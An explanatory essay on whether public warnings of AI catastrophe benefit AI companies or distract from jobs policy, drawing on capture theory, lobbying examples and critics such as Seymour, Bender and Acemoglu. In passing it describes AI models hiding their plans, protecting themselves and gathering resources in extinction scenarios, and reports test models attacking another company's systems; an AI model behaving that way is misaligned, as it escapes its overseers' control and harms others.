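# Do warnings of AI catastrophe serve the AI industry or distract from economic policy?

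## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have issued such warnings for decades. Since 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have issued them too, which has made the warnings themselves a subject of dispute. Critics say that the warnings benefit those companies, and that they draw political attention away from harm AI already does, above all to people's jobs. The two complaints usually appear together, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the other.

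### Who has warned, and when

The mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in 1965. He suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might keep doing so, with each improvement making the next easier, until it far exceeded human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scenarios in this literature into two groups. In one, people misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen, or cause a disaster with it by accident. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist correction. Writers call both existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. However, Swoboda and colleagues note that both advocates and critics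 switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying which they mean.

Before 2023, most of the people making this argument were researchers and advocates. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, circulated a letter asking AI laboratories to halt training for six months. Elon Musk signed it, but the laboratories did not stop training.

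Two months later the company heads joined in. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which urges the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, a member of Congress, Bill Gates and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a short preamble, the statement is meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously. The sentence itself proposes no law and mentions no other harm from AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks,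 also urged action on immediate risks, naming malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment but not job losses. The same day, a Los Angeles Times (2023) headline asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

In the next big statement, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on building AI that outperforms the best human minds (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 22 October 2025). The ban would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the economist Daron Acemoglu among the signatories, but no head of a leading AI company. Its list of dangers begins with economic displacement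 and ends with extinction.

The companies returned to the subject at length in 2026. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* set out to map the risks of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his concession that it is awkward for a chief executive to name AI companies as a source of danger. In June he asked that the government be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net at the same time. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary.

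The warnings were most prominent in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Days later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the internet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

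These warnings come with different demands. A one-sentence statement requires almost no sacrifice from a signatory. A ban would end the business, or its most ambitious part. Amodei's September plan falls between the two. It would put outside evaluators inside the laboratories and give rivals an antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate.

### Two claims that can come apart

The industry-interest claim is that warnings of catastrophic risk benefit AI companies, whether or not the speakers are sincere. *Views on AI aren't binary* lists the supposed benefits: the warnings advertise the product as powerful, attract investment, give executives influence over policy, and draw scrutiny away from matters such as copyright.

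The distraction claim holds that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to, or action on, the harms AI is said to be causing already, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and labour displacement. Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or bargaining power by workers whose tasks AI takes over. It includes the loss to a translator who keeps her clients but accepts a lower rate because they could use a machine. It doesn't fit neatly among present harms, since much of the argument concerns jobs that people expect to lose later, and some of the most prominent forecasts come from the same executives who warn of catastrophe.

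Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from critics' articles, and their version includes the claim that AI companies benefit. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk brings hype, investment and policy debates dominated by executives, and its second is that these effects distract from real harms. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the matter, as many of the critics do.) The reconstruction is a fair picture of how critics write, but either effect can occur without the other. Suppose the warnings persuade investors that AI is powerful and company valuations rise, while a legislature passes wage insurance in the same session. The companies have then gained without the legislature neglecting jobs. Or suppose a legislature spends a year on a licensing law that costs AI companies heavily, and a bill on layoffs fails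 because the committee has no time for it. Then the distraction claim is true, but the companies are worse off.

### Sincerity, gain and effect

Arguments about the warnings tend to conflate three questions: whether the speakers mean what they say, whether they or their companies gain, and whether policy changes as a result.

The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the industry is best stated without a theory of anyone's motives, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* allows that Amodei may have benevolent intentions but argues that his proposals would still give established firms a cartel. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a similar point about academics and civil society groups, who may promote corporate interests without intending to.

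President Trump reasoned in the other direction. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His question assumes that executives speak only in their own interest, but it is hard to tell what that interest is. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), written before the company heads spoke up, found that researchers and chief executives had reason to play the danger down, because admitting it could bring regulation, a moratorium or an outright ban. It explained the industry's silence by the same financial interest that critics now use to explain its alarm. Anyone who argues from interest has to say which companies gain, how they gain, and what changed.

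Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words, though they too can be ambiguous. Coxon gave up a job. OpenAI said that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company's post on the "real competitive cost". According to Anews, the same post gives this as a reason for common standards, which would hold rivals to similar caution. Both a frightened company and one that wants to slow its competitors would write this.

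A warning's prominence is a poor guide to its effect. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump then refused a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. They may be right about the motive, but the essay did not initially persuade the two governments that mattered most.

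### Capture and agenda-setting

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for proving it. An investigator must offer a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because an industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, through a legislator's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

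The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper founded the modern theory, thought instead that one should deduce a policy's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss cite another economist, Roger Noll, who replied that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. They are just as strict about documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. It proves only what one interested observer expected, and a leaked memo from an AI company would have the same limit.

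Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. So a finding that Anthropic shaped a safety law to suit its preferences would not by itself be a reason to repeal the law.

Lancieri and Zingales propose a quicker check, the "screaming test". A rule that works for consumers must hurt the industry a little, so if the industry does not protest, the rule is probably either useless or profitable for the industry. Researchers can measure protest by comments filed, lobbying money and donations to candidates who favour repeal. The test suits an industry whose companies share one interest, which AI companies do not obviously do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI said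 that governments must ultimately set the rules and no single laboratory should decide the pace. The test also cannot show whether a company keeps quiet because it will profit from the rule or because it thinks the rule is necessary.

Lancieri and Zingales also describe a subtler kind of capture, in which officials act in good faith on information that favours the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) sees AI as especially exposed to this, because policymakers who know they understand little about it turn to the dominant companies for expertise. *Brainrot* (2026) includes other special interests in its definition of capture and points out that think tanks, nonprofits and academics also press their concerns on governments. The three-part standard therefore applies to a safety charity or a labour group as much as to OpenAI.

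Agenda-setting is influence over which problems get discussed and decided, rather than over the decision itself. If a committee holds three hearings on AI-made pathogens and none on layoffs, someone has set its agenda, even if every bill on pathogens then fails. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk shape institutional agendas and funding priorities. Agenda-setting requires no captured regulator and no intent to mislead, so it describes the distraction claim better than regulatory capture does.

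### What each claim predicts

The industry-interest claim risks being stretched to fit any evidence. If a company supports a safety law, a critic can say that it wants a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that makes it harder for new firms to compete. If the company opposes the law, a critic can say that its warnings were for show. Either may be true of a given company and a given law, but these versions of the claim make opposite predictions, so one lobbying record cannot confirm both.

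| Version of the claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies gain favourable rules | They support the safety laws their warnings invite, and those laws burden small rivals most | They fight those laws, or back laws that fall mainly on themselves |
| Companies gain goodwill and avoid binding rules | They warn in general terms, prefer voluntary pledges and oppose specific bills | They back binding bills with penalties |
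| Companies gain investment | Funding rises after warnings by more than new products would explain | Funding follows product releases and ignores warnings |
| The public is distracted | People who read about extinction worry less about jobs | Their worry about jobs holds steady or grows |
| The press and lawmakers are distracted | Attention to jobs falls when attention to extinction rises | Both rise together, or attention to jobs simply follows the layoffs |
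| Action on jobs suffers | Governments and funders drop or delay work on labour displacement as warnings spread | Governments that hear few warnings do just as little |

Timing alone will mislead in several of these rows. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the release of ChatGPT probably raised investment in AI and, through it, concern about existential risk. Investment and concern would then rise together even if the warnings attracted no money. Timing could also hide a real distraction effect. If layoffs mount during the months when warnings spread, coverage of jobs may grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the warnings. A researcher needs to compare people, places or periods to say what the warnings did.

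The available methods provide that comparison to different degrees. Survey experiments can test whether a warning changes what readers worry about, but not what legislators do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), for example, reports three experiments that showed different AI headlines to groups drawn from 10,800 people. Content analysis, in which researchers categorise texts by fixed rules and count them, can test whether news coverage of one danger shrinks as coverage of another grows. Studies of hearings and consultations, such as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) on the US Senate's sessions of 2023 and 2024, can show whose problems lawmakers took up. Interviews and internal documents are the best evidence of intent, though Olney's letter is a caution. Companies' positions on particular bills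 can distinguish firms that want regulation from firms that only talk about it. Funding records can show who funds the people making each argument, but not whether the money changed their minds. The record of policy on AI and jobs can show whether governments acted on labour displacement while the warnings spread, but not what they would have done without them.

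## Arguments that the warnings benefit AI companies

A warning of catastrophe could help an AI company by making its product look powerful, by prompting laws that smaller rivals cannot afford to obey, or by letting it offer voluntary standards before a legislature writes binding ones. Critics often make all three arguments at once, but the second and third conflict, because a company that hopes a licensing law will shut out its rivals has no reason to delay that law.

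### Danger as advertising

One argument is that warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising. When an executive or researcher says AI could escape human control and kill everyone, listeners infer that the technology must be extraordinarily powerful. Customers then expect it to handle ordinary work, and investors expect its makers to be worth a great deal. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that anything able to wipe out civilisation can presumably manage your inbox. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share listings and need a product that justifies the price. He thinks the warnings help sell that product, whether or not the speakers intend them to.

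Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to AI insiders in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which appeared shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, had backed Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Seymour accepts that both are sincere but objects to their use of the word "goal". Researchers say that a language model has goals because this helps them predict its output, just as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. In the extinction scenario, the goal must also cause the model to protect itself, hide its plans and gather resources. Seymour thinks the warnings are persuasive because they slide from the first, harmless meaning to the second.

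He also offers an explanation for why people who fear extinction keep building AI. "The risk is the justification", he writes: if careful companies stop, careless ones will get there first. By this reasoning, a greater danger is a stronger reason to fund the careful company. In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport mocks the same logic by imagining a glossy paper in which Ford warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames but pleads that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist.

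Other critics think the warnings give AI companies credibility. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, complains that journalists quote the leading laboratories on how soon human-level AI will arrive, although the laboratories are selling it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly criticises interviewers in the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. A company whose staff are the accepted experts on a danger will probably also get a say in what to do about it.

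These arguments work better when the dangerous ability is also a useful one. A model that can break into software can also help its owner secure software, so a warning about hacking comes close to a product demonstration. An AI that hides its aims from its owner is more like Newport's burning truck, which nobody wants to buy. Coxon's warning was mainly of this kind, so it would be an odd sales pitch, though it could still impress people who see the danger as a sign of general intelligence.

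The companies' paid advertising supports the same conclusion. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The pitch to investors seems equally practical. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that AI companies promise investors a machine that can do workers' jobs, with employers and the AI company splitting the workers' salaries. If Doctorow is right, the pitch depends on investors believing that AI will replace workers, and warnings of extinction add little to it. Olson wrote in April 2026 that executives had already replaced talk of existential risk with warnings about jobs and cybersecurity. Extinction was back in the headlines by September, so any such switch was short-lived.

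The argument is weakest where it assumes that the technology can do much less than its makers say. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the article, Seymour also dismisses as hype OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He objects that OpenAI built on the work of two mathematicians and that nobody had reviewed the proof. OpenAI denies having seen their work, and the dispute over credit continues. But a computer has checked the proof, as Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), so the ability was real. Seymour's argument is stronger for an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. He argues that OpenAI had given the models the tools and loosened their restrictions, so they did what it had set them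 up to do, yet the story that spread was of machines escaping human control.

### Two models withheld as dangerous

If the warnings were mostly advertising, they would probably exaggerate what the products can do. Companies have twice withheld a model, citing its danger, and those cases allow a rough check.

Critics can point to GPT-2, an early text-writing model that OpenAI said in 2019 it would keep from general release because it was too dangerous. OpenAI released it later anyway, and by Olson's account the only result was greater curiosity about the company. This shows that the fear was exaggerated, or at least that the delay didn't hurt OpenAI's reputation. It does not show that OpenAI invented the fear to get attention, since people who are sincerely worried about a new technology also make bad forecasts.

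A later case is harder for critics who argue that the warnings benefit AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in several operating systems. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could secure their software first. Olson noted Anthropic's slick video and its preparations for a share listing, but conceded that outsiders could not yet judge the claim.

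Outsiders have since judged many of the claims about Mythos. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic's own *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the model, working with one researcher, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Companies' accounts of their own products deserve suspicion, but HAWK's designers, who had no motive to flatter Anthropic, withdrew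 it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

So Anthropic exaggerated at most the part of its warning about finding flaws. The warning was almost certainly good publicity too. Anthropic also gave up fairly little by its restraint, because on 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two months may have been the time it took to build the safeguards, or a convenient length for an exclusive preview. We cannot tell which from the warning's accuracy, because a true statement about a powerful product sells it at least as well as a false one.

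### Rules that keep rivals out

The argument about barriers to entry comes from economics and is older than the AI industry. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked how an industry would most like the state to use its power to compel people. An industry might want cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Limits on entry have an advantage over cash, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who then share it. Stigler used this reasoning to explain American oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation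 in 1938.

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, even if it doesn't keep them out of the market. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Stigler found something similar in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across all the states, he found stricter limits where railroads made shorter hauls, which trucks threatened most, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads could bear the weight. The rules reflected the railroads' interests but also those of others, including the public's interest in its roads.

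The economist Bruce Yandle used bans on Sunday alcohol sales to explain how regulations win support. Baptists made the moral case for the bans, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. Legislators could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral case. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In Yandle's model, the two groups don't need to conspire, and the arrangement works best if the Baptists are sincere.

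However, the model assumes that both groups want the same law. A licence for advanced AI might please both a safety charity and a large laboratory, but a ban on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute wants, would also stop the laboratory's own work on it. Critics who use the model therefore have to say which law they mean.

Thomas Metcalf applied the theory to AI in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that summarises the paper, his reasons are technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few firms. Captured rules could entrench those firms and put unjust barriers in front of smaller developers. Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and, according to the same summary, finds them insufficient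 or undeveloped. His argument that the conditions for capture exist is a good reason to read a bill closely, but it falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that a rule favouring incumbents gives a few companies a large gain and harms everyone else a little, so only the companies have reason to organise. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the courts and to the general law on fraud and injury. That conclusion would also suit an AI company that wanted no new rules, which is a reason to check the regulatory capture argument for self-interest as strictly as the warnings.

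Another difficulty, described in ProMarket (2021), is that Stigler's theory explains the origins of regulation poorly, because industries have opposed too many new rules to have acquired them all. Laws on AI safety are new rules, so the theory is least reliable in the case where critics of the warnings want to apply it.

In a March 2024 report commissioned by the US government, Jeremie and Edouard Harris recommended that Congress outlaw training models above some level of computing power, perhaps just above the level used for GPT-4 and Gemini. Developers would need permission to train and release models above a lower level. The authorities would also consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bender remarked that the bar is always conveniently just beyond what companies have already built. The cap would let the leading companies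 keep selling their existing models, but it would also stop them from improving on those models while everyone else caught up, and few market leaders would choose that. A ban on publishing weights fits Bender's suspicion better, since it would hurt companies that give their models away but not those that charge for access.

### One compliance cost, three companies

Whether a safety law keeps new companies out of the market depends largely on its details. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of rules that would require official approval for advanced AI, notes that, according to several analyses, such rules would probably concentrate development in large organisations.

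Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for outside safety tests, keep records and report incidents, and complying costs each one $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized challenger | $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
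| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the start-up gives up half its revenue, a share 1,000 times the large laboratory's, and will probably close or never open. If start-ups would otherwise have taken 1 per cent of the laboratory's sales, or $200 million, and the laboratory makes a profit of 25 cents on each dollar, the law protects $50 million of its profit by keeping them out. The laboratory pays $10 million under the law and ends up $40 million better off than without it, so if it cared only about money, it should lobby for the bill.

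With the exemption, the laboratory still pays its $10 million, but the start-ups pay nothing and take their 1 per cent of sales. The laboratory is $10 million worse off than with no law, so the same selfish laboratory should lobby against the bill instead of for it.

The exemption does not help the mid-sized challenger, which bears 20 times the large laboratory's burden with or without it. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million also owes $10 million, about 2 per cent of its revenue. The exemption therefore removes the barrier to entry but leaves a smaller barrier to growth. A large laboratory might still favour a law with the exemption if it fears one mid-sized rival more than a hundred start-ups.

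Critics who cite Stigler seldom mention that he expected regulation to favour small firms. Legislators respond to firms' political strength as well as their sales, and he thought this gives small firms more influence under regulation than in an open market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Some proposed AI rules similarly spare small developers by applying only above a certain training cost or amount of computing power. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, admit that such thresholds are a crude guide to risk, but defend them as perhaps the only workable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

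A rule may be good even if it profits a developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory to study companies that build general models and companies that adapt them for particular uses. In their model, badly set minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the builder does less and relies on what the law requires of the adapter. Better rules improve safety and leave both companies better off.

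### Standards in place of law

AI companies could also gain by keeping binding law away, a criticism that comes partly from within safety research. Yew and Judge (2025), both affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety techniques can themselves work as a kind of lobbying. They start from a study of file-sharing networks by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished between avoiding a law, as the designers of file-sharing software tried to do with copyright, and changing it, mainly by lobbying.

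In their account, a company first promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. The company describes the tests as rigorous, so the promise seems to make a law unnecessary. If a legislature proposes one, the company replies that the science of testing is too young to support it. Amodei made this argument about a California bill in 2024, citing the "nascency" of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the field "nascent" a year earlier, when it urged the US government to help the science mature. Governments and universities then join the research, some of it funded by companies, and their involvement lends authority to a system that remains voluntary.

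Yew and Judge have good evidence that this system of AI testing requires little of the companies. Anthropic said in 2023 that its policy would not alter current uses of its model, Claude. The UK's institute for testing AI often keeps its findings private, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. They do not claim that the tests fail to protect anyone. They also do not show that any particular law was delayed by the argument that the science of testing is still young. That argument may have been correct, because a legislature that writes today's tests into law could be stuck with bad ones.

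Casper and colleagues answer that point by distinguishing rules about what a developer may do with its systems from rules about how it must do its work. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but not delaying a duty to register models or report incidents, since those duties would supply the missing knowledge. They list 15 measures of this second kind, and in February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met one of them, by having an AI safety institute.

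Casper and colleagues also compare the call for more evidence to the response of earlier industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, which all stressed scientific doubt and asked for more research. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against the California bill, and ask the reader to guess which is which. They also found that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list.

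The tobacco industry's history fits poorly with the claim that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies, because tobacco companies profited from denying danger and would have been badly hurt by a chief executive who called cigarettes a threat to humanity. An AI company could use warnings to look responsible and gain influence over policy, then ask legislators to wait for better science. But it could also ask for the delay without giving the warning. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked legislators to hold off until researchers understand AI's marginal risks, in a post that opposed letting "existential angst" guide policy. Such requests are therefore good evidence that some companies want to avoid binding law, but weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe help them do it.

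### What the warnings cost the companies

Many defenders of the warnings reply that no sane marketing department would choose this message. Someone who believes that a product may kill everyone has more reason to ask the government to shut down its maker than to buy a subscription. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban drew on that fear. Eight days before it published Seymour's article, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and as a reason to take on the concentrated power of the AI industry.

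Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular and says that investors' bets on it will pay off only if people agree to use it in every part of their lives. This complicates the argument that warnings benefit AI companies, because a warning that raises a company's share price may also make the public less willing to have its product in schools and hospitals.

The warnings also create a legal risk for AI companies. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which a company's internal communication about risk contributed to its defeat in court. They quote advice that firms should not let engineers put such concerns in an email, because an opposing lawyer may read it to a jury. A chief executive who predicts disaster in a public essay ignores that advice, and plaintiffs could use the essay as evidence if the disaster happens.

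These drawbacks make the warnings a stranger sales technique than critics acknowledge, but a company that expects no ban or lawsuit soon could still come out ahead. The warnings bring attention and capital immediately, while a ban needs a legislative majority and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff and usually an injury. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who face the consequences, since founders can sell shares within a few years and later managers may have to face the juries.

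The other common reply is that a warning can be both profitable and true. Companies that sell smoke alarms gain when people worry about fire, but fire is still a real danger. Serazio also accepts that the risks can be real along with the rewards. Whether Seymour is right that a language model has no goals of its own has to be judged by evidence about language models, not by Anthropic's finances. Equally, an accurate warning can still lead to a law that protects incumbents, and a researcher who is right about the danger may be wrong about the remedy.

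Critics who treat the warnings only as a sales pitch risk losing influence over AI policy. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the left will come to see this as a "generational mistake". Achiam works for a company that gains when people take AI seriously, so his claim needs the same scrutiny as a warning from any other executive or employee. But if he is right, the people most inclined to tax, unionise or break up the AI companies will have the least influence over the rules.

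## Arguments that the warnings distract from jobs and other present harms

Warnings of catastrophe can distract from lost jobs only if the two subjects compete for something scarce, such as time, money or expertise. A legislature has a fixed number of committee days, and a newspaper has one front page. Few officials can read both a technical paper and a draft bill, and one who spends the year on AI-made pathogens can't spend it on layoffs. Jobs could also be neglected because of how governments define "AI safety". If it means preventing disasters, wages fall outside the work of the institutes governments have founded for it, however many people those institutes employ.

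Distraction is hard to measure when attention to a subject is growing fast. Suppose a committee holds four sessions on AI in one year, two of them about jobs. Warnings of extinction then make AI a bigger topic, and the next year the committee holds twenty sessions, four of them about jobs. The share of sessions about jobs has fallen from a half to a fifth, but the number has doubled. A critic of the warnings will cite the share, and a defender will cite the number. The distraction claim depends on how many sessions on jobs the committee would have held without the warnings, which could be fewer or more than four.

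### Doomsday tomorrow, harm today

The best-known version of the complaint is an editorial in *Nature* from June 2023, a month after the company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price, whose reply appears below, quotes them as calling the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand". Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editors' two reasons. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine feeds a race between nations, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second, the only one strictly about attention, is that a small group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the discussion and crowds out everyone else.

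That August, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender took up the complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, but much of their case concerns work. They argue that software that manages workers makes wage theft routine, and that contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data to keep chatbots from producing the worst material. Employers also lay people off from stable jobs and rehire them at lower pay to correct AI output, a practice they connect to the Hollywood strikes of 2023. They think company laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention" by publishing reports on imaginary scenarios, and that companies then offer the White House "toothless" voluntary commitments.

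Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. That claim now looks wrong. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shares many of their worries, said in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still believe it. Their complaint about work still holds, because language models threaten more jobs if they can reason.

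Executives have also complained that the warnings distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems deserve our full attention, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Strict rules on the most advanced models might have constrained both men's companies. If financial interest is a reason to distrust executives who warn of catastrophe, it is equally a reason to distrust executives who call the warnings a distraction.

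### The economists and the direction of technology

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made the argument about jobs for longer than most. In an early Washington Post article he told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focus on what AI was already doing, above all to employment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that a present danger is no evidence against a future one, just as the wildfires that climate change is already making worse are no reason to forget about famine in 2100. Alexander also read a paper, linked in the article, that Acemoglu had co-written. It found that firms exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it found no detectable effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. So the harm to jobs was also largely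 a forecast at that point.

The threat to jobs is itself partly speculative, although critics usually frame the dispute as real harms against speculative ones. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that there was little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding and that employment in customer service had barely moved. Acemoglu's greatest fear about work, like the fear of a machine takeover, concerns something that has not happened yet. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for mass unemployment has to accept that governments should sometimes prepare for things that experts dispute.

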